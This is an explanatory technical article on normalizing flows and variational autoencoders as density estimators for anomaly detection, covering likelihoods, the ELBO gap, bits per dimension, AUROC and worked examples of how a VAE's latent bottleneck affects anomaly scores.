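# Normalizing flows and variational autoencoders as density estimators, and what the latent bottleneck does to anomaly scores

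## Densities, likelihoods and anomaly scores

Normalizing flows and variational autoencoders (VAEs) are generative models, which are statistical models that can produce new examples similar to those they were fitted to. Both use a neural network to convert latent variables, hidden quantities that follow a simple distribution, into data such as an image, a table row or a detector reading. In a flow this conversion is invertible, so the flow needs exactly as many latent variables as each data point has values. A VAE usually has far fewer, and researchers call its narrow latent space a bottleneck.

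Both models can also score an input that they did not generate. The flow returns a density, a measure of how much probability the model places around that input, and the VAE returns a lower bound on the log-density. Engineers have tried to use these numbers for anomaly detection, which means finding inputs that differ from those seen before, such as a fraudulent payment or a damaged product on a conveyor belt. Anomalies are scarce in such settings, and Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* that the few available examples seldom cover every kind of anomaly. The usual approach is therefore to model only the normal data and treat departures from the model as suspect.

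### Density and probability

Suppose a factory makes bolts whose lengths follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, a bell curve, with a mean of 50 mm and a standard deviation of 0.1 mm. The probability that a bolt measures exactly 50 mm is zero. The probability that it measures between 49.99 and 50.01 mm is about 0.08. Dividing this by the width of the interval, 0.02 mm, gives about 4 per millimetre. The density at 50 mm is the value this quotient approaches as the interval shrinks around 50 mm.

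A density is thus probability per unit of volume, where "volume" means length for a single measurement and its many-dimensional counterpart for an image. It can exceed 1, because only the total area under the curve has to equal 1. It also depends on the units, so measuring the same bolts in metres raises the peak to about 4,000 per metre. Integrating a density over a region gives a probability.

Density estimation means recovering a density from samples. For the bolts, this requires estimating only two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation. Images follow no such simple formula, and older general-purpose methods such as the histogram often fail in very high dimensions, according to *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025). Flows and VAEs are attempts to estimate densities with neural networks.

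### Bishop's proposal

The idea of using a density to detect unfamiliar inputs goes back to Bishop's 1994 paper *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. Bishop was concerned that industry was reluctant to rely on neural networks because nobody could show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. He saw novel inputs, which differ significantly from the training data, as an important potential source of error. He described a quantitative procedure for assessing novelty and tested it on monitoring oil flow in multiphase pipelines, which carry oil together with other fluids.

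Later authors take from him the rule of fitting a density model to the training inputs and accepting a new input only if its density exceeds a threshold. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, describe the common choice of threshold, which makes the accepted region hold a fixed share of the probability, for example 95%. For the bolts, that region runs from 49.80 to 50.20 mm, and the threshold is the density at its edges, about 0.58 per millimetre. A bolt of 50.5 mm has a density of roughly 0.000015 per millimetre, so the inspector sets it aside.

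Low density is treated as the mark of an anomaly partly because of wording. As Le Lan and Dinh remark, people expect anomalies to be unlikely, and statisticians use the word "likelihood" for densities. But infinitely many regions hold 95% of the probability. An inspector could discard only the bolts in a band about 0.0125 mm wide around 50 mm and still keep 95% of them. Ruling this out requires what Ruff and colleagues call the concentration assumption, that normal data are concentrated in a small region of high density while anomalies may lie anywhere.

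A more formal defence comes from Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, who build on Bishop's argument. Let p(x) be the density of normal inputs, and let a fraction α of all inputs be anomalies that spread evenly, with constant density c. Bayes' rule then gives

probability that x is an anomaly = αc / (αc + (1 − α) p(x)).

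Only p(x) varies on the right-hand side, so the probability that x is an anomaly always rises as the density falls. If 1% of bolts are faulty and the faulty ones spread evenly between 45 and 55 mm, a 50 mm bolt has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of being faulty, and a 50.5 mm bolt about a 99% chance. Järve and colleagues show that when anomalies are spread evenly, no other score detects more of them at the same false alarm rate.

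This depends on the lengths of faulty bolts being evenly spread. If a worn machine produced faulty bolts that all measured 50.01 mm, the density rule would accept them all, however well the inspector had estimated the density curve.

The inputs that such a rule is meant to catch have several names. Ruff and colleagues illustrate them with cats: to a model of cats, a dog is an anomaly, a rare breed is an outlier and a new breed is a novelty, though essentially the same methods detect all three. Neural network researchers more often distinguish in-distribution inputs, which come from the same source as the training data, from out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from another. The choice of term affects how methods are tested. According to Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, novelty-detection tests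 typically hold back some classes of a single dataset, whereas OOD tests typically bring in a different dataset. Ruff and colleagues also distinguish low-level anomalies, such as a cut in a carpet's texture, from semantic ones, such as a dog among cats. A dog can be closer, pixel by pixel, to a cat with similar fur than another breed of cat is.

### Training by maximum likelihood

The log-likelihood of an input is the logarithm of the density that a model assigns to it. Logarithms turn products into sums and keep extreme values readable. With natural logarithms, the 50 mm bolt has a log-likelihood of 1.4 and the 50.5 mm bolt has one of −11.1. Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the model's parameters to maximize the average log-likelihood of the training examples.

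This amounts to bringing the model close to the true distribution in one particular sense. Write p for the true density of the data and q for the model's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model is

KL(p ‖ q) = E[log p(x)] − E[log q(x)],

where E denotes the average over inputs x from the true distribution. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. The first term does not involve the model at all, so raising the average log-likelihood, which estimates the second term, is the same as lowering the divergence. Both averages run over in-distribution inputs only. Nothing in the formula mentions the density at any particular unfamiliar input; the sole restraint there is that the model's total probability must come to 1.

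Duarte and colleagues note that a sufficiently flexible model trained without constraints would converge on infinitely thin spikes, one at each training example, and would give zero density to everything else, including new examples of the same kind. Researchers therefore evaluate density models on test data not used in training.

They usually report the result for images in bits per dimension:

bits per dimension = −log₂ q(x) / D,

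where D is the number of values in the input. A lower figure means a higher density. The division is there because log-likelihoods grow with the size of the input, as *Improved Techniques for Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Diffusion ODEs* (2023) explains, so that raw totals for large and small images are hard to compare.

The unit has a concrete reading, but it takes a small trick to earn it. Pixels are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and a continuous density could reach any height it liked by placing spikes on the whole numbers. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, describe the standard remedy, which is to add random noise between 0 and 1 to every pixel value. The average log-likelihood of the noisy data can then never exceed that of a matching model which assigns true probabilities to the original pixels. Since −log₂ of a probability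 is the length in bits of an ideal lossless code, bits per dimension approximates the storage that each colour value would need after compression. (On pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, one has to add 8 to the formula, for the same reason that the density of the bolts changed with the unit.)

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a small version of Glow, a normalizing flow, on colour photographs with 3,072 values each. They measured 3.46 bits per dimension on the test photographs, which is a typical figure. That comes to about 10,600 bits per photograph, compared with 24,576 without compression. Large differences in density look small when measured in bits per dimension. If two such images differ by one bit per dimension, one has a density 2³⁰⁷² times the other's.

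A model with a good likelihood can still generate poor samples. Theis and colleagues describe a model that draws from an excellent density 1% of the time and from white noise the other 99%. Its density is everywhere at least a hundredth of the excellent one, so its log-likelihood is lower by at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, per image. For an image of 3,072 values, that is about 0.002 bits per dimension, even though 99% of the samples are noise.

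### Thresholds and AUROC

An anomaly score is a number computed for an input, which a user flags as anomalous if the score exceeds a threshold. Bits per dimension can be used as an anomaly score because it rises as the density falls. Another option is a VAE's reconstruction error, the difference between an input and what the model returns after compressing and restoring it. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms on normal inputs but more missed anomalies, so researchers prefer to evaluate scores with a measure that covers all thresholds.

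That measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Take three normal inputs and two anomalies, and suppose that two different models give them these scores:

| Input | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal 1 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Normal 2 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Normal 3 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Anomaly 1 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Anomaly 2 | 4.2 | 2.3 |

With model A, a threshold of 4.0 catches one of the two anomalies and raises no false alarms. Lowering it to 3.5 only adds a false alarm, on the third normal input. Lowering it to 3.2 catches both anomalies, still with one false alarm. The ROC curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs flagged as the threshold falls. For model A, its height is 1/2 over the first third of the horizontal axis and 1 over the rest, so the area under it is 1/6 + 2/3 = 5/6, or about 0.83.

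A quicker way to compute the AUROC is to count pairs, because it equals the chance that a random anomaly scores as more anomalous than a random normal input. Three normal inputs and two anomalies make six pairs, and the anomaly has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6. Only the order of the scores matters, as Järve and colleagues note, so density, log-likelihood and bits per dimension all give the same AUROC on inputs of equal size. The AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare anomalies are, which can make a detector look better than it would be in use. If one input in 1,000 is anomalous, a threshold that catches every anomaly and flags 5% of normal inputs still produces about 50 false alarms per anomaly.

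Model B scores both anomalies below all three normal inputs, so it ranks none of the six pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0. An uninformative score would rank half the pairs correctly on average, giving an AUROC near 0.5. An AUROC near 0 means that the score separates the two groups almost perfectly but ranks them in the wrong order. Reversing the sign would turn 0 into 1, but a user could only do that safely by knowing in advance that the coming anomalies will score low, because the reversed detector would miss any that score high.

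### The image collections and the question

Five public image datasets recur in the experiments. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, such as dogs, horses and trucks. Each is 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 input values. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains images of digits on houses in the same format. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits at 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 values, and Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST. CelebA contains celebrity portraits, which experimenters shrink to suit the comparison, for example to 32 × 32 pixels (3,072 values) or 64 × 64 pixels (12,288 values). Training and test images need to be the same size because a standard flow accepts only one input size. A typical experiment trains a model on Fashion-MNIST and tests it on MNIST, or trains on CIFAR-10 and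 tests on SVHN.

By Bishop's rule, the flow is the natural choice because it gives the exact density of any input, whereas the VAE gives a bound that, as Duarte and colleagues warn, may lie far below the true value. But Nalisnick and colleagues found that trained models of both kinds can rate some unfamiliar images as more likely than familiar ones. The flow also has to model all 3,072 values in a photograph without compression, while the VAE's bottleneck discards some information. If real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, what the VAE fails to restore may be a better sign of an unfamiliar input than any density. This leaves the question of which model flags unfamiliar inputs more reliably, and why.

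## How a flow computes an exact density and a VAE a lower bound

The latent variables of both models usually follow the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every direction. A flow pairs each latent point with exactly one data point, so the density of an input follows from the density of its paired latent point and how much the network stretches space when mapping one to the other. In a VAE, every latent point could have produced the input with some probability, and adding up all their contributions takes too much computation.

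In the formulas below, as in papers on these models, p(x) is the density the model assigns, written q(x) above, and q is the VAE's encoder.

### The change-of-variables formula

The bolt example is already a simple flow. If lengths are normally distributed with a mean of 50 mm and a standard deviation of 0.1 mm, the function f(x) = (x − 50) / 0.1 converts each length into a value z that follows the standard normal distribution. It also converts an interval 0.001 mm wide into one 0.01 wide. Both intervals contain the same bolts and so have the same probability, which means the density per millimetre is ten times the density on the z scale. The standard normal density at z = 0 is 0.399, so the density at 50 mm is 3.99 per millimetre, which matches the earlier figure of about 4.

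For other smooth invertible functions of one variable, the slope |f′(x)| takes the place of the factor 10, and it can differ from point to point. With D variables, f sends a tiny box around x to a tiny slanted box around z. The ratio of their volumes is the absolute value of the determinant of the Jacobian J(x), the D × D table of partial derivatives of each output with respect to each input. Taking logarithms gives the change-of-variables formula:

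log p(x) = log p₀(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|,

where p₀ is the density of the latent variables, which researchers call the base distribution. The second term is the volume term. The derivation involves no approximation, and this is the sense in which a flow's density is exact.

The two terms oppose each other in training. With a standard normal base, the first term is −½‖f(x)‖² plus a constant, so it rises as training inputs move towards the origin of the latent space. On its own, it would drive the network to map all the data to one point. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models*, explain that the volume term prevents this, because mapping inputs closer together shrinks the determinant. The base usually stays fixed because, as Nalisnick and colleagues point out, training could otherwise flatten it towards a uniform distribution and leave a trivial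 model.

### One coupling layer by hand

Computing the determinant of a general D × D table takes a number of operations that grows with D³. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, with D = 3,072, that means tens of billions of operations for a single image. The affine coupling layer, which Kolesnikov, Pinto and Tschannen (2024), in *Jet*, credit to an earlier flow called RealNVP, avoids the cost. It splits the input into two halves, x₁ and x₂, copies the first and rescales and shifts the second:

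z₁ = x₁

z₂ = x₂ · exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁)

A neural network computes the log-scale s and the shift t from x₁ alone.

Let the input be x = (1, 2), and let the "network" be the pair of functions s(x₁) = 0.5 x₁ and t(x₁) = −x₁. Then s = 0.5 and t = −1, and the output is z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 2 × 1.649 − 1 = 2.297. The Jacobian at this input is:

| | Derivative with respect to x₁ | Derivative with respect to x₂ |
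|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1 | 0 |
| z₂ | 0.649 | 1.649 |

Its determinant is 1 × 1.649 − 0 × 0.649 = 1.649, and the logarithm of that is 0.5, which is s. Only the entry 0.649 contains derivatives of the network, and it is multiplied by zero. The determinant is therefore no harder to compute however large and complicated the network is. For longer inputs, the log-determinant is the sum of all the log-scales.

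The log-density of z under a two-dimensional standard normal is −log(2π) − ½(1² + 2.297²) = −4.98. Adding the volume term of 0.5 gives log p(x) = −4.48, a density of about 0.011 per unit of area. Inverting the layer means copying x₁ = 1 from z₁, computing s and t from it again, and solving x₂ = (2.297 + 1) / 1.649 = 2, which doesn't require inverting the network that computes s and t.

One such layer leaves half of the input unchanged, so designers stack many layers with different splits and sum their log-determinants. Kolesnikov and colleagues stacked between 16 and 128 coupling layers. They got their best results with four layers that split the colour values inside each image patch for every layer that split the image into regions.

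### The price of exactness

The formula puts three constraints on the network. The latent space must have exactly as many dimensions as the data, because otherwise the Jacobian is not square and has no determinant. The function must be invertible everywhere. The determinant must be fast to compute, because training computes it for every image at every step.

Zhai and colleagues suspect that flows fell behind other image generators because nobody had an architecture that met these constraints and still trained stably at scale. Shirvani's survey *Image Generation Models* (2026) adds that the constraints can make training and sampling require a lot of compute at high resolution, and *Normalizing Flow Maps* (2026) still lists numerical instability and architectural restrictions as obstacles.

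Computer arithmetic can also make a density inaccurate even when it is exact in theory. Kolesnikov and colleagues warn that modern chips often multiply matrices in half precision, which rounds away most of the random noise that researchers add to whole-number pixels. The log-likelihood then looks better than it is. They avoided this by running the splitting and merging steps in full precision.

### The VAE's integral

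A VAE generates an input in two steps. It draws a latent vector z from a prior distribution p(z), usually a standard normal, and a decoder network converts z into a distribution p(x | z) over possible inputs. The density of an input x sums over every z that could have led to it:

p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz.

This integral has no closed form because the decoder is a neural network. With 64 latent variables, a grid of only ten points per variable would need 10⁶⁴ runs of the decoder. Drawing latent vectors at random from the prior hardly helps, because nearly all of them decode to images unlike x and contribute almost nothing to the integral. The vectors that contribute most lie in a region so small that random draws will almost never hit it.

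The VAE's second network, the encoder, narrows the search by returning, for each input x, a distribution q(z | x) over the latent vectors likely to have produced it. This is typically a normal distribution whose mean and variance depend on x. It approximates the true posterior p(z | x), which follows from the decoder and the prior by Bayes' rule but requires the unknown p(x).

### The evidence lower bound and its gap

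Bayes' rule states that p(x) = p(x, z) / p(z | x) for every z. Taking logarithms, and both adding and subtracting log q(z | x), gives

log p(x) = [log p(x, z) − log q(z | x)] + [log q(z | x) − log p(z | x)].

Now average both sides over latent vectors drawn from the encoder's distribution. The left side does not depend on z and stays as it is. The average of the second bracket is the KL divergence from the encoder's distribution to the true posterior. The average of the first bracket is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, and so

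ELBO(x) = log p(x) − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x)).

A KL divergence is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds the log-density. It equals the log-density only where the encoder returns the true posterior. Nobody can compute the gap directly, but the ELBO itself has a form that involves only known quantities:

ELBO(x) = E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)),

with E again the average over the encoder's latent vectors. The first term measures how well the decoder restores the input, and the second is a charge for moving the encoder's distribution away from the prior. Training maximizes the average ELBO over the training examples, which raises their density, shrinks their gaps, or does some of both.

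A model with a single latent variable shows how the gap can affect an anomaly score. Let z be standard normal, and let the decoder return a normal distribution with mean z and variance 1. The integral can be solved exactly here, so we know that x is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, and that the true posterior is normal with mean x/2 and variance ½. Suppose the encoder returns the correct posterior for x = 2, but for x = 1 it places the mean at 1.5 instead of 0.5.

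| Input | Log-density | Gap | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | −1.52 | 1.00 | −2.52 |
| x = 2 | −2.27 | 0.00 | −2.27 |

The input x = 2 is more unusual by density, but x = 1 is more unusual by ELBO. A constant gap between the log-density and the ELBO would not change the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores, but a gap that varies between inputs can change that order.

In trained models, the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood varies across inputs. In *Likelihood Regret*, Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) took VAEs trained on photographs or clothing, froze the decoder and optimized the encoder further for one test image at a time. The estimated log-likelihood typically rose more for images from a foreign dataset than for familiar ones, and the paper uses the size of this rise, called likelihood regret, as an anomaly score. An encoder learns to approximate the posterior only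 for the kind of input in its training set, so we should expect larger errors on other inputs. These errors lower the ELBO of unfamiliar images, which, if anything, helps a detector that treats low values as suspicious.

### Tightening the bound with more samples

A better estimate of log p(x) comes from drawing K latent vectors z₁, …, z_K from the encoder's distribution and averaging their importance weights, w_k = p(x, z_k) / q(z_k | x). The expected value of each weight is exactly p(x). The logarithm of a fluctuating average lies, on average, below the logarithm of its expected value, so the quantity

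L_K(x) = E[log((w₁ + … + w_K) / K)]

is again a lower bound. With K = 1 it is the ELBO. As K grows, the average fluctuates less and the bound climbs towards log p(x). Shirvani traces this importance-weighted bound to a 2016 model of the same name, and Xiao and colleagues use it to estimate the likelihoods of their VAEs.

In the one-variable example, the gap of 1.00 at x = 1 falls to about 0.003 with 1,000 samples. The improvement depends on how far off the encoder is. If it had missed the posterior's mean by 3 instead of 1, half of the true posterior would lie in a region that receives only about one sample in 90,000, so 1,000 samples would usually miss that half. The bound therefore tightens most slowly for the inputs whose posteriors the encoder approximates worst, which are often the inputs of interest in anomaly detection.

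Another way to narrow the gap is to discard unsuitable samples. *Implicit Variational Rejection Sampling* (2026) describes a method that accepts each latent vector with a probability that falls as q(z | x) grows relative to p(x, z). Stricter settings bring the distribution of accepted vectors closer to the true posterior but reject more samples. The method cannot compute the density ratio it needs, so a separate network estimates it. The proof that stricter settings tighten the bound assumes this estimate is perfect. If it isn't, the result may exceed the true log-likelihood.

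### Exact for the model's own density

A flow computes the exact density p(x) under its model, which may differ from the density of the data. Suppose a factory has two machines, one making bolts around 49.8 mm long and the other around 50.2 mm, each with a standard deviation of 0.05 mm. A flow that can only shift and scale, like the one at the start, fits a single bell curve that peaks at 50 mm. The flow's density there is 1.94 per millimetre, which is the correct value for that curve. The true density at 50 mm is about 0.003 per millimetre, because hardly any bolts have that length.

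Stacking layers removes this limitation. An autoregressive flow is a relative of the coupling flow that rescales each value according to the values before it. A single block always gives each value a bell-shaped distribution once the earlier values are known. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *STARFlow* that three or more blocks with alternating orders can approximate any continuous density. With two blocks, only the last value keeps the bell shape, which they consider negligible for images. In practice, Zhai and colleagues found that a one-block model failed to fit the data at all, while a two-block model did reasonably well.

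But the proof is about what a large enough network could represent, and training has only finitely many examples. Kolesnikov and colleagues found that their flows soon overfitted the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet. Larger models kept improving when trained on more than ten times as many images. All of these flows compute their own density exactly, but some estimate the density of the data clearly worse than others.

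### Whole-number pixels and different decoders

Digital images cause a further complication. Before a flow can model their whole-number pixels, researchers add the uniform noise that Theis and colleagues described, a step known as dequantisation. The probability that the flow implicitly gives to a whole-number image x is then the integral of its density over the unit cube above x:

P(x) = ∫ p(x + u) du, with every component of u between 0 and 1.

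This integral is as impractical to compute as the VAE's, so researchers report the average of log p(x + u) over random noise instead. The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so the reported figure is a lower bound on log P(x). For example, if a pixel has the value 130 and the flow's density is 0.02 between 130 and 130.5 and 0.06 between 130.5 and 131, the probability of the pixel value is 0.04, which is a negative log-likelihood of 4.64 bits. Averaging over the noise gives 4.85 bits. The two figures are equal only if the density is constant across the unit interval.

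So on images a flow's published figure is also a bound, though for a different reason than a VAE's. Designers can tighten it by learning the shape of the noise. Flow++ (2019) did this with a second, small flow that plays much the same role as a VAE's encoder. Kolesnikov and colleagues left out the second flow for simplicity, and their model still did slightly better on 64 × 64 images, with 3.66 bits per dimension against 3.69. On 32 × 32 images it did slightly worse until they added training data.

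A VAE does not need the noise if its decoder returns a probability for each of the 256 possible pixel values. Xiao and colleagues used such a decoder, so their ELBO directly bounds the log-probability of the image. According to Shirvani, most plain VAEs instead have a normal decoder, which returns a density. If a normal decoder with a standard deviation of 0.01 grey levels reproduces a pixel exactly, the density there is about 40 per grey level. This corresponds to −5.3 bits, and no real code can have a negative length. Such figures are not comparable with a flow's, but adding uniform noise makes them so, as *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) notes. The correction for rescaled pixels also depends on the scale. Zhai and colleagues use −1 to 1, which requires adding 7 bits per dimension instead of 8.

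Even when conventions match, the same design can produce very different figures. The original Glow reached 3.35 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, while Nalisnick and colleagues got 3.46 from a smaller version and Xiao and colleagues got 4.05.

### Transformer flows and recent VAEs

Flows regained ground in density estimation when researchers rebuilt them around transformers, the networks behind today's language models. Zhai and colleagues, at Apple, call their version TarFlow. It cuts an image into patches, and a transformer computes a shift μ and a log-scale α for each patch from the patches before it:

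z_i = (x_i − μ_i) · exp(−α_i).

No output depends on a later patch, so the Jacobian is triangular and its log-determinant is minus the sum of the log-scales. The next block processes the patches in reverse order. Generating an image is slow because it means solving for one patch after another, but an anomaly detector only needs to compute densities, which takes a single parallel pass.

TarFlow scored 2.99 bits per dimension on 64 × 64 ImageNet photographs, the first result below 3. The table compares it with other flows and VAEs. The VAEs are hierarchical, meaning they stack many layers of latent variables. *Hierarchical VAE with a Diffusion-based VampPrior* (Kuzina and Tomczak, 2024) introduced one of them, DVP-VAE, while NVAE and CR-NVAE are older.

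| Model | Type | Test images | Bits per dimension | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | Flow | ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 3.81 | Zhai and colleagues |
| Flow++ | Flow | ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 3.69 | Zhai and colleagues |
| Jet | Flow | ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 3.66 | Kolesnikov and colleagues |
| Jet, pretrained on a larger image set | Flow | ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 3.58 | Kolesnikov and colleagues |
| Very Deep VAE | VAE | ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 3.52 | Zhai and colleagues |
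| TarFlow | Flow | ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 2.99 | Zhai and colleagues |
| Flow++ | Flow | CIFAR-10 | 3.08 | Kolesnikov and colleagues |
| Jet, pretrained on a larger image set | Flow | CIFAR-10 | 3.02 | Kolesnikov and colleagues |
| NVAE with rejection sampling | VAE | CIFAR-10 | 2.76 | *Implicit Variational Rejection Sampling* |
| DVP-VAE | VAE | CIFAR-10 | 2.73 | *Implicit Variational Rejection Sampling* |
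| CR-NVAE, with altered copies of the training images | VAE | CIFAR-10 | 2.51 | *Implicit Variational Rejection Sampling* |
| CR-NVAE with rejection sampling | VAE | CIFAR-10 | 2.43 | *Implicit Variational Rejection Sampling* |

On ImageNet the best flow beats the best VAE by 0.53 bits per dimension, or about 6,500 bits per image, although the VAE dates from 2021. On CIFAR-10 the VAEs lead, and their true likelihoods may be even better, since a VAE's figure is a bound. The two figures that involve rejection sampling are exceptions because they rely on an estimated density ratio. The gap between TarFlow and Jet also calls for some caution. *A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR datasets* (2017) shows that there are two separately made collections of shrunken ImageNet images. Kolesnikov and colleagues used the 2017 collection for Jet, while Zhai and colleagues cite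 the older one for TarFlow, and the way an image was shrunk affects how well any model can compress it.

Anomaly-detection experiments usually use much weaker models than these. Xiao and colleagues' VAE reached 4.12 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, about 1.7 worse than the best VAE in the table.

Since TarFlow, flow researchers have mostly worked on image quality. They usually measure it by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. STARFlow, by Gu and colleagues, runs its flow on the output of a pretrained autoencoder, which shrinks a 256 × 256 image to a 32 × 32 grid. Its FID is 2.40, versus 4.69 for a comparable flow on pixels. *SRC-Flow* (2026) reports 1.65 with a more compact representation. For large images, *Flowing Backwards* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also runs its flow in a VAE's latent space.

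These systems put a bottleneck in front of the flow. STARFlow's training objective is an ELBO in which the flow serves as the prior, so the flow's density is exact only for the compressed image, and its score cannot reflect anything the autoencoder discards.

Newer flows also differ from older ones in the noise they add. TarFlow's result of 2.99 bits used uniform noise with a standard deviation of about 0.002 on pixels scaled from −1 to 1. When Zhai and colleagues generated images from a model trained with this noise, they had constant numerical problems and got nothing sensible. Normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 solved this, but the flow then models the density of visibly noisy images, and converting that into a probability for the clean image is much harder. *Normalizing Trajectory Models* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes an exact likelihood for a whole sequence of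 images with decreasing noise.

Reducing the noise further is difficult. In *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained one flow on many noise levels and set the lowest at 0.01 because training became unstable below that. They attribute the instability to the log-likelihood, which has no upper limit near the thin region of space that real images occupy.

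## What each model does with directions in which the data hardly vary

A photograph of a face can change realistically in a limited number of ways, such as a turn of the head or a dimmer light. Almost any other change to its pixels produces an image that no camera would record. This is an example of the manifold hypothesis, which holds that high-dimensional data lie on or near a curved surface (a manifold) with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. The number of dimensions of that surface is the data's intrinsic dimension. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies that estimated the intrinsic dimension of common image datasets, and all of them found it to be orders of magnitude smaller than the number of input values.

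An unfamiliar input can lie off this surface, or on it but far from most of the data. A line in a plane is the simplest case where both can happen.

### A worked example on a line

In a simple example, a VAE has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and one latent variable z with a standard normal prior. Its decoder returns a normal distribution with mean (3z, 0) and standard deviation 0.5 in both directions. Every decoder mean lies on the horizontal axis, so the model's samples vary widely along this axis and only the noise moves them off it. Integrating over z gives a normal distribution for x, with variance 3² + 0.5² = 9.25 horizontally and 0.25 vertically.

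Point A = (0, 2) lies directly above the centre, four standard deviations off the line, and has a log-density of −10.26. Point B = (15, 0) lies on the line, 4.9 standard deviations from the centre, and has a log-density of −14.42. Both are unusual inputs, since the average log-density for inputs drawn from the model is −3.26.

Because the model is linear and its distributions are normal, the true posterior of z is normal, with mean 12x₁/37 and variance 1/37. Suppose the encoder returns exactly this posterior. Its output then doesn't depend on x₂, which is pure noise. The encoder therefore maps A to the latent mean 0, which the decoder maps to (0, 0), at a distance of 2 from A. It maps B to the latent mean 4.86, which the decoder maps to (14.59, 0), at a distance of 0.41 from B.

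The two terms of the ELBO follow from these numbers:

reconstruction term = −log(2π · 0.25) − 2 · (squared reconstruction error + 9/37)

KL term = ½ · (squared latent mean + 1/37 − 1 + log 37)

The 9/37 reflects the encoder's remaining uncertainty about z, which the decoder multiplies by 3.

| | A = (0, 2) | B = (15, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared reconstruction error | 4 | 0.16 |
| Squared latent mean | 0 | 23.7 |
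| Reconstruction term | −8.94 | −1.27 |
| KL term | 1.32 | 13.15 |
| ELBO (reconstruction term minus KL term) | −10.26 | −14.42 |
| Log-density | −10.26 | −14.42 |

Inputs drawn from the model have an average squared reconstruction error of 0.26, and more than 40% of them have a larger error than B's 0.16. Using reconstruction error alone would therefore catch A and miss B. The squared latent mean catches B and misses A, because it averages about 1 for normal inputs and gives A the most ordinary value possible. The full ELBO catches both, and it equals the log-density because the encoder returns the true posterior.

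A linear flow with the same covariance gives the same log-densities. It divides x₁ by 3.04 (the square root of 9.25) and x₂ by 0.5, which sends A to (0, 4) and B to (4.93, 0). The base log-densities of these points are −9.84 and −14.00. The volume term is −log(3.04 × 0.5) = −0.42 for both, so the totals are again −10.26 and −14.42. The flow keeps the thin direction and stretches it until it has the same spread as the others, while the VAE drops it from the latent space and models it with the decoder's noise. In this example the bottleneck changes which partial scores are available, but it does not change the density.

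### What the bottleneck restricts

A VAE's latent bottleneck limits only the surface of decoder means, and inputs off that surface still have a positive density. Point A, for example, is not the decoder mean for any value of z, but it has a positive density because the noise around each decoder mean extends over the whole plane. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2022) point out more generally, in *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models*, that such noise gives a VAE a strictly positive density everywhere, whatever the size of its latent space.

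The misunderstanding probably comes partly from how people generate images. Brehmer and Cranmer (2020), in *Flows for simultaneous manifold learning and density estimation*, point out that one can output the decoder mean without adding noise. Images made this way lie on the surface, but they don't follow the density p(x) that was fitted in training.

The noise level also sets the exchange rate between the two kinds of departure. The table keeps the decoder mean at (3z, 0) and varies only the noise:

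| Noise standard deviation | Log-density of A | Log-density of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.99 | −14.24 |
| 0.5 | −10.26 | −14.42 |
| 0.05 | −799.94 | −12.44 |

Input B ranks as more anomalous than input A when the noise level is high, and the order reverses when it is low. If the noise level is learned in training, the data determine it. According to the 2024 survey by Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues, engineers often fix it in advance instead, and their choice then partly determines which anomalies the ELBO ranks highest.

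### Away from the training data

Real encoders and decoders are nonlinear networks, and training constrains them only near the training data. Suppose an encoder trained on no inputs like A returned a latent mean of 1 instead of 0, with the same variance. The decoder would then reconstruct A as (3, 0), and the squared reconstruction error would rise from 4 to 13. The ELBO would fall by 18.5, to −28.8, although the log-density of A would still be −10.26.

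Encoder errors can only lower the ELBO, but decoder errors can raise or lower it. Reconstructing B takes a latent value near 5, and values beyond 4 almost never occur in training, so the decoder has to extrapolate. If its curve of means bends away from the axis there, B will have a large reconstruction error. If the curve instead swings back and passes close to A, the model will reconstruct A well. Neither can happen in the linear example.

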